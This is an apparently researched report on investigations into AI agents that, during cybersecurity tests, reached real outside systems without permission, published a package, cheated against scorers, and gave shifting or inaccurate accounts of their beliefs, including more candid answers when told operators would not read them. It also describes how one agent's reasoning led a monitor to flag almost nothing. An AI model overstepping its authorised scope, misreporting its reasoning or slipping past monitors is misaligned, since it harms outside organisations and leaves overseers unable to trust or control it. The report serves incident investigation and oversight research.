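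Even under the new explanation, there was an operational failure. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so an incident record should list both the open connection and the model's conduct. Anthropic gave its July explanation only a week after the review began. It was right to notify the affected organisations quickly, but it could have described the facts without yet classifying the failure.

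### What happened when Anthropic altered the evidence

To test its explanations, Anthropic changed parts of the first three transcripts and replayed them from important points. Another language model then judged whether the model being tested still took the harmful action.

| Transcript | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before it committed to publishing the package | Evidence that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test in about 45% |
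| Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, and it almost always only read pages or data |
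| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, where it had stopped | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | 0% stopped |
| Research model | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real | 100% stopped |

The results suggest that incidents that look alike can have different explanations. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence made no difference, but it usually held back when told that it had no permission. With more evidence, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but it continued at the same rate until a statement left no doubt. Describing the real world better in the prompt might therefore have helped neither model much, but a clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped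 both.

The replays also weakened the main reason for optimism in July. The research model did decide to stop, but this outcome was unusual, and the original transcript alone couldn't have shown how rare it was. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped later in the other replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

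In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. This suggests that an agent's recent actions can outweigh an instruction that is still in its prompt.

These experiments have weaknesses. Claude simulated the replies of outside systems in the longer replays, and those replies can't have matched the originals perfectly. Each replay also began in the middle of a run, so the model may have continued a pattern already present in the text. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between altered and unaltered versions than in any single percentage.

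The retailer could use the same method to check for a hidden instruction. It would take the stored prompt of the second model call, delete the suspicious sentence from the attachment's text, and compare the database queries the model writes with and without that sentence. If the broad query appeared only when the sentence was present, that would be much better evidence that the sentence caused the query than a similarity between the two.

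### How far can a model's own account be trusted?

Anthropic's investigators also paused the transcripts and asked the models what they thought they were doing. The answers were useful evidence, but they depended heavily on what was asked and when. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of replies. When Anthropic next asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it had no permission.

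In 13% of ordinary replies, Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause harm. The figure was 27% when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer. When the investigators followed up an admission by asking why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of what it believed.

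Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of beliefs they hadn't written down. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Such tools can invent descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its investigators still trust written reasoning and direct answers more than the newer methods, mainly because researchers have less experience interpreting the newer methods' results.

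A model's account can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcripts. On the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor flagged the research model's transcript only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It found nothing suspicious in the tool calls themselves.

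Written reasoning was more helpful in OpenAI's case, where the agents described their attempts to cheat quite openly. Companies therefore shouldn't simply remove the reasoning from what a monitor reads. They could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person look at any agent run that the monitor flags either time.

### The search for a root cause in training

Anthropic searched the training of its models to find out why they had learned to reason badly, and found no single root cause.

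One possible explanation was that training had rewarded biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes of five recent models, but the rate didn't increase during training. Anthropic also looked for cases where a model excused a reckless act on a website on the grounds that the site was only a simulation. In the relevant tasks, this happened in about 0.14% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.21%, yet that model later behaved much better in tests, so the frequency of the behaviour in training is a poor explanation on its own.

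The evidence is better for a training decision that Anthropic now regards as a mistake. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept that a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible. It released the version without this training because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse safety results were within normal variation.

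Anthropic later retrained the model from a midpoint in its training, using a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a lower score means less biased reasoning, the average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the retrained one. Retraining tests a cause more directly than counting bad episodes does. But the improvement was partial, and the result doesn't explain the incidents involving other models.

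Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation that will initially last eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is broader access than METR had at OpenAI.

### Comparing the cases

The investigations depended on different records, and most of them began with a signal from somewhere other than the runs in question.

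| Case | First signal | Time to detection | Decisive record | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, investigated by Hugging Face | Several related security signals | Within about two and a half days of the first data loss | The agents' action log from a code sandbox | The model's identity and its reasoning |
| The same intrusion, investigated by OpenAI | An alert about a separate attack on its own systems | About eight days, and another day to link it to Hugging Face | Matching credentials, server name and outside account; transcripts for the motive | Replays of the main model |
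| Anthropic's first three incidents | OpenAI's public disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest | Transcripts, and later altered replays | An alert from the time of the runs |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | A check of the transcripts to be shared with METR | About seven months | Transcript | Altered replays, which Anthropic had not yet run |

Hugging Face was much quicker to detect an incident than OpenAI or Anthropic because it was monitoring its own systems for intruders. OpenAI and Anthropic had far more detailed records of the agents' behaviour, but nobody had read the relevant transcripts in time. Unless a company has a way to pick out the important transcripts, it can store a complete record of an incident for months without knowing it happened.

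Network evidence was most useful for detection. The probing that OpenAI's tool detected on 27 June led responders to the right evaluation, and a server name later helped link the two companies' investigations. Anthropic acknowledges that a more thorough review of network logs could have revealed its problem sooner. Network monitoring works especially well for a test that is supposed to have no internet access, because a single outside connection shows that something is wrong. The retailer has no equally simple check, because its server contacts outside companies on every ticket.

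Network records were much less useful for explaining behaviour. Traffic could have shown that Opus 4.7 had reached a real company, but not that the model assumed it had permission. Traffic also could not have distinguished an agent looking for solutions from one looking for clues about a scorer.

### Who investigated, and what they investigated

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published most of their transcripts, so outsiders can't check the classifications or repeat most of the experiments. Anthropic did release the Mythos 5 transcript. Hugging Face's account is a valuable check because the company had no reason to protect OpenAI, but it covers only what the agents did, not why.

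METR's report is more independent, though not completely. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also says that wanting to keep companies willing to share such information influenced some judgement calls in writing the report, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or try to confirm it.

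Nearly all the runs were also cybersecurity tests, in which the developers had told the models to attack something and removed safeguards that customers' systems normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The rates from these investigations are therefore a poor guide to how often a support agent would do something similar.

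The investigators also had advantages that an ordinary operator lacks. Anthropic had the transcripts, models and training records, and could run thousands of altered replays, while the retailer could at best replay its own runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.
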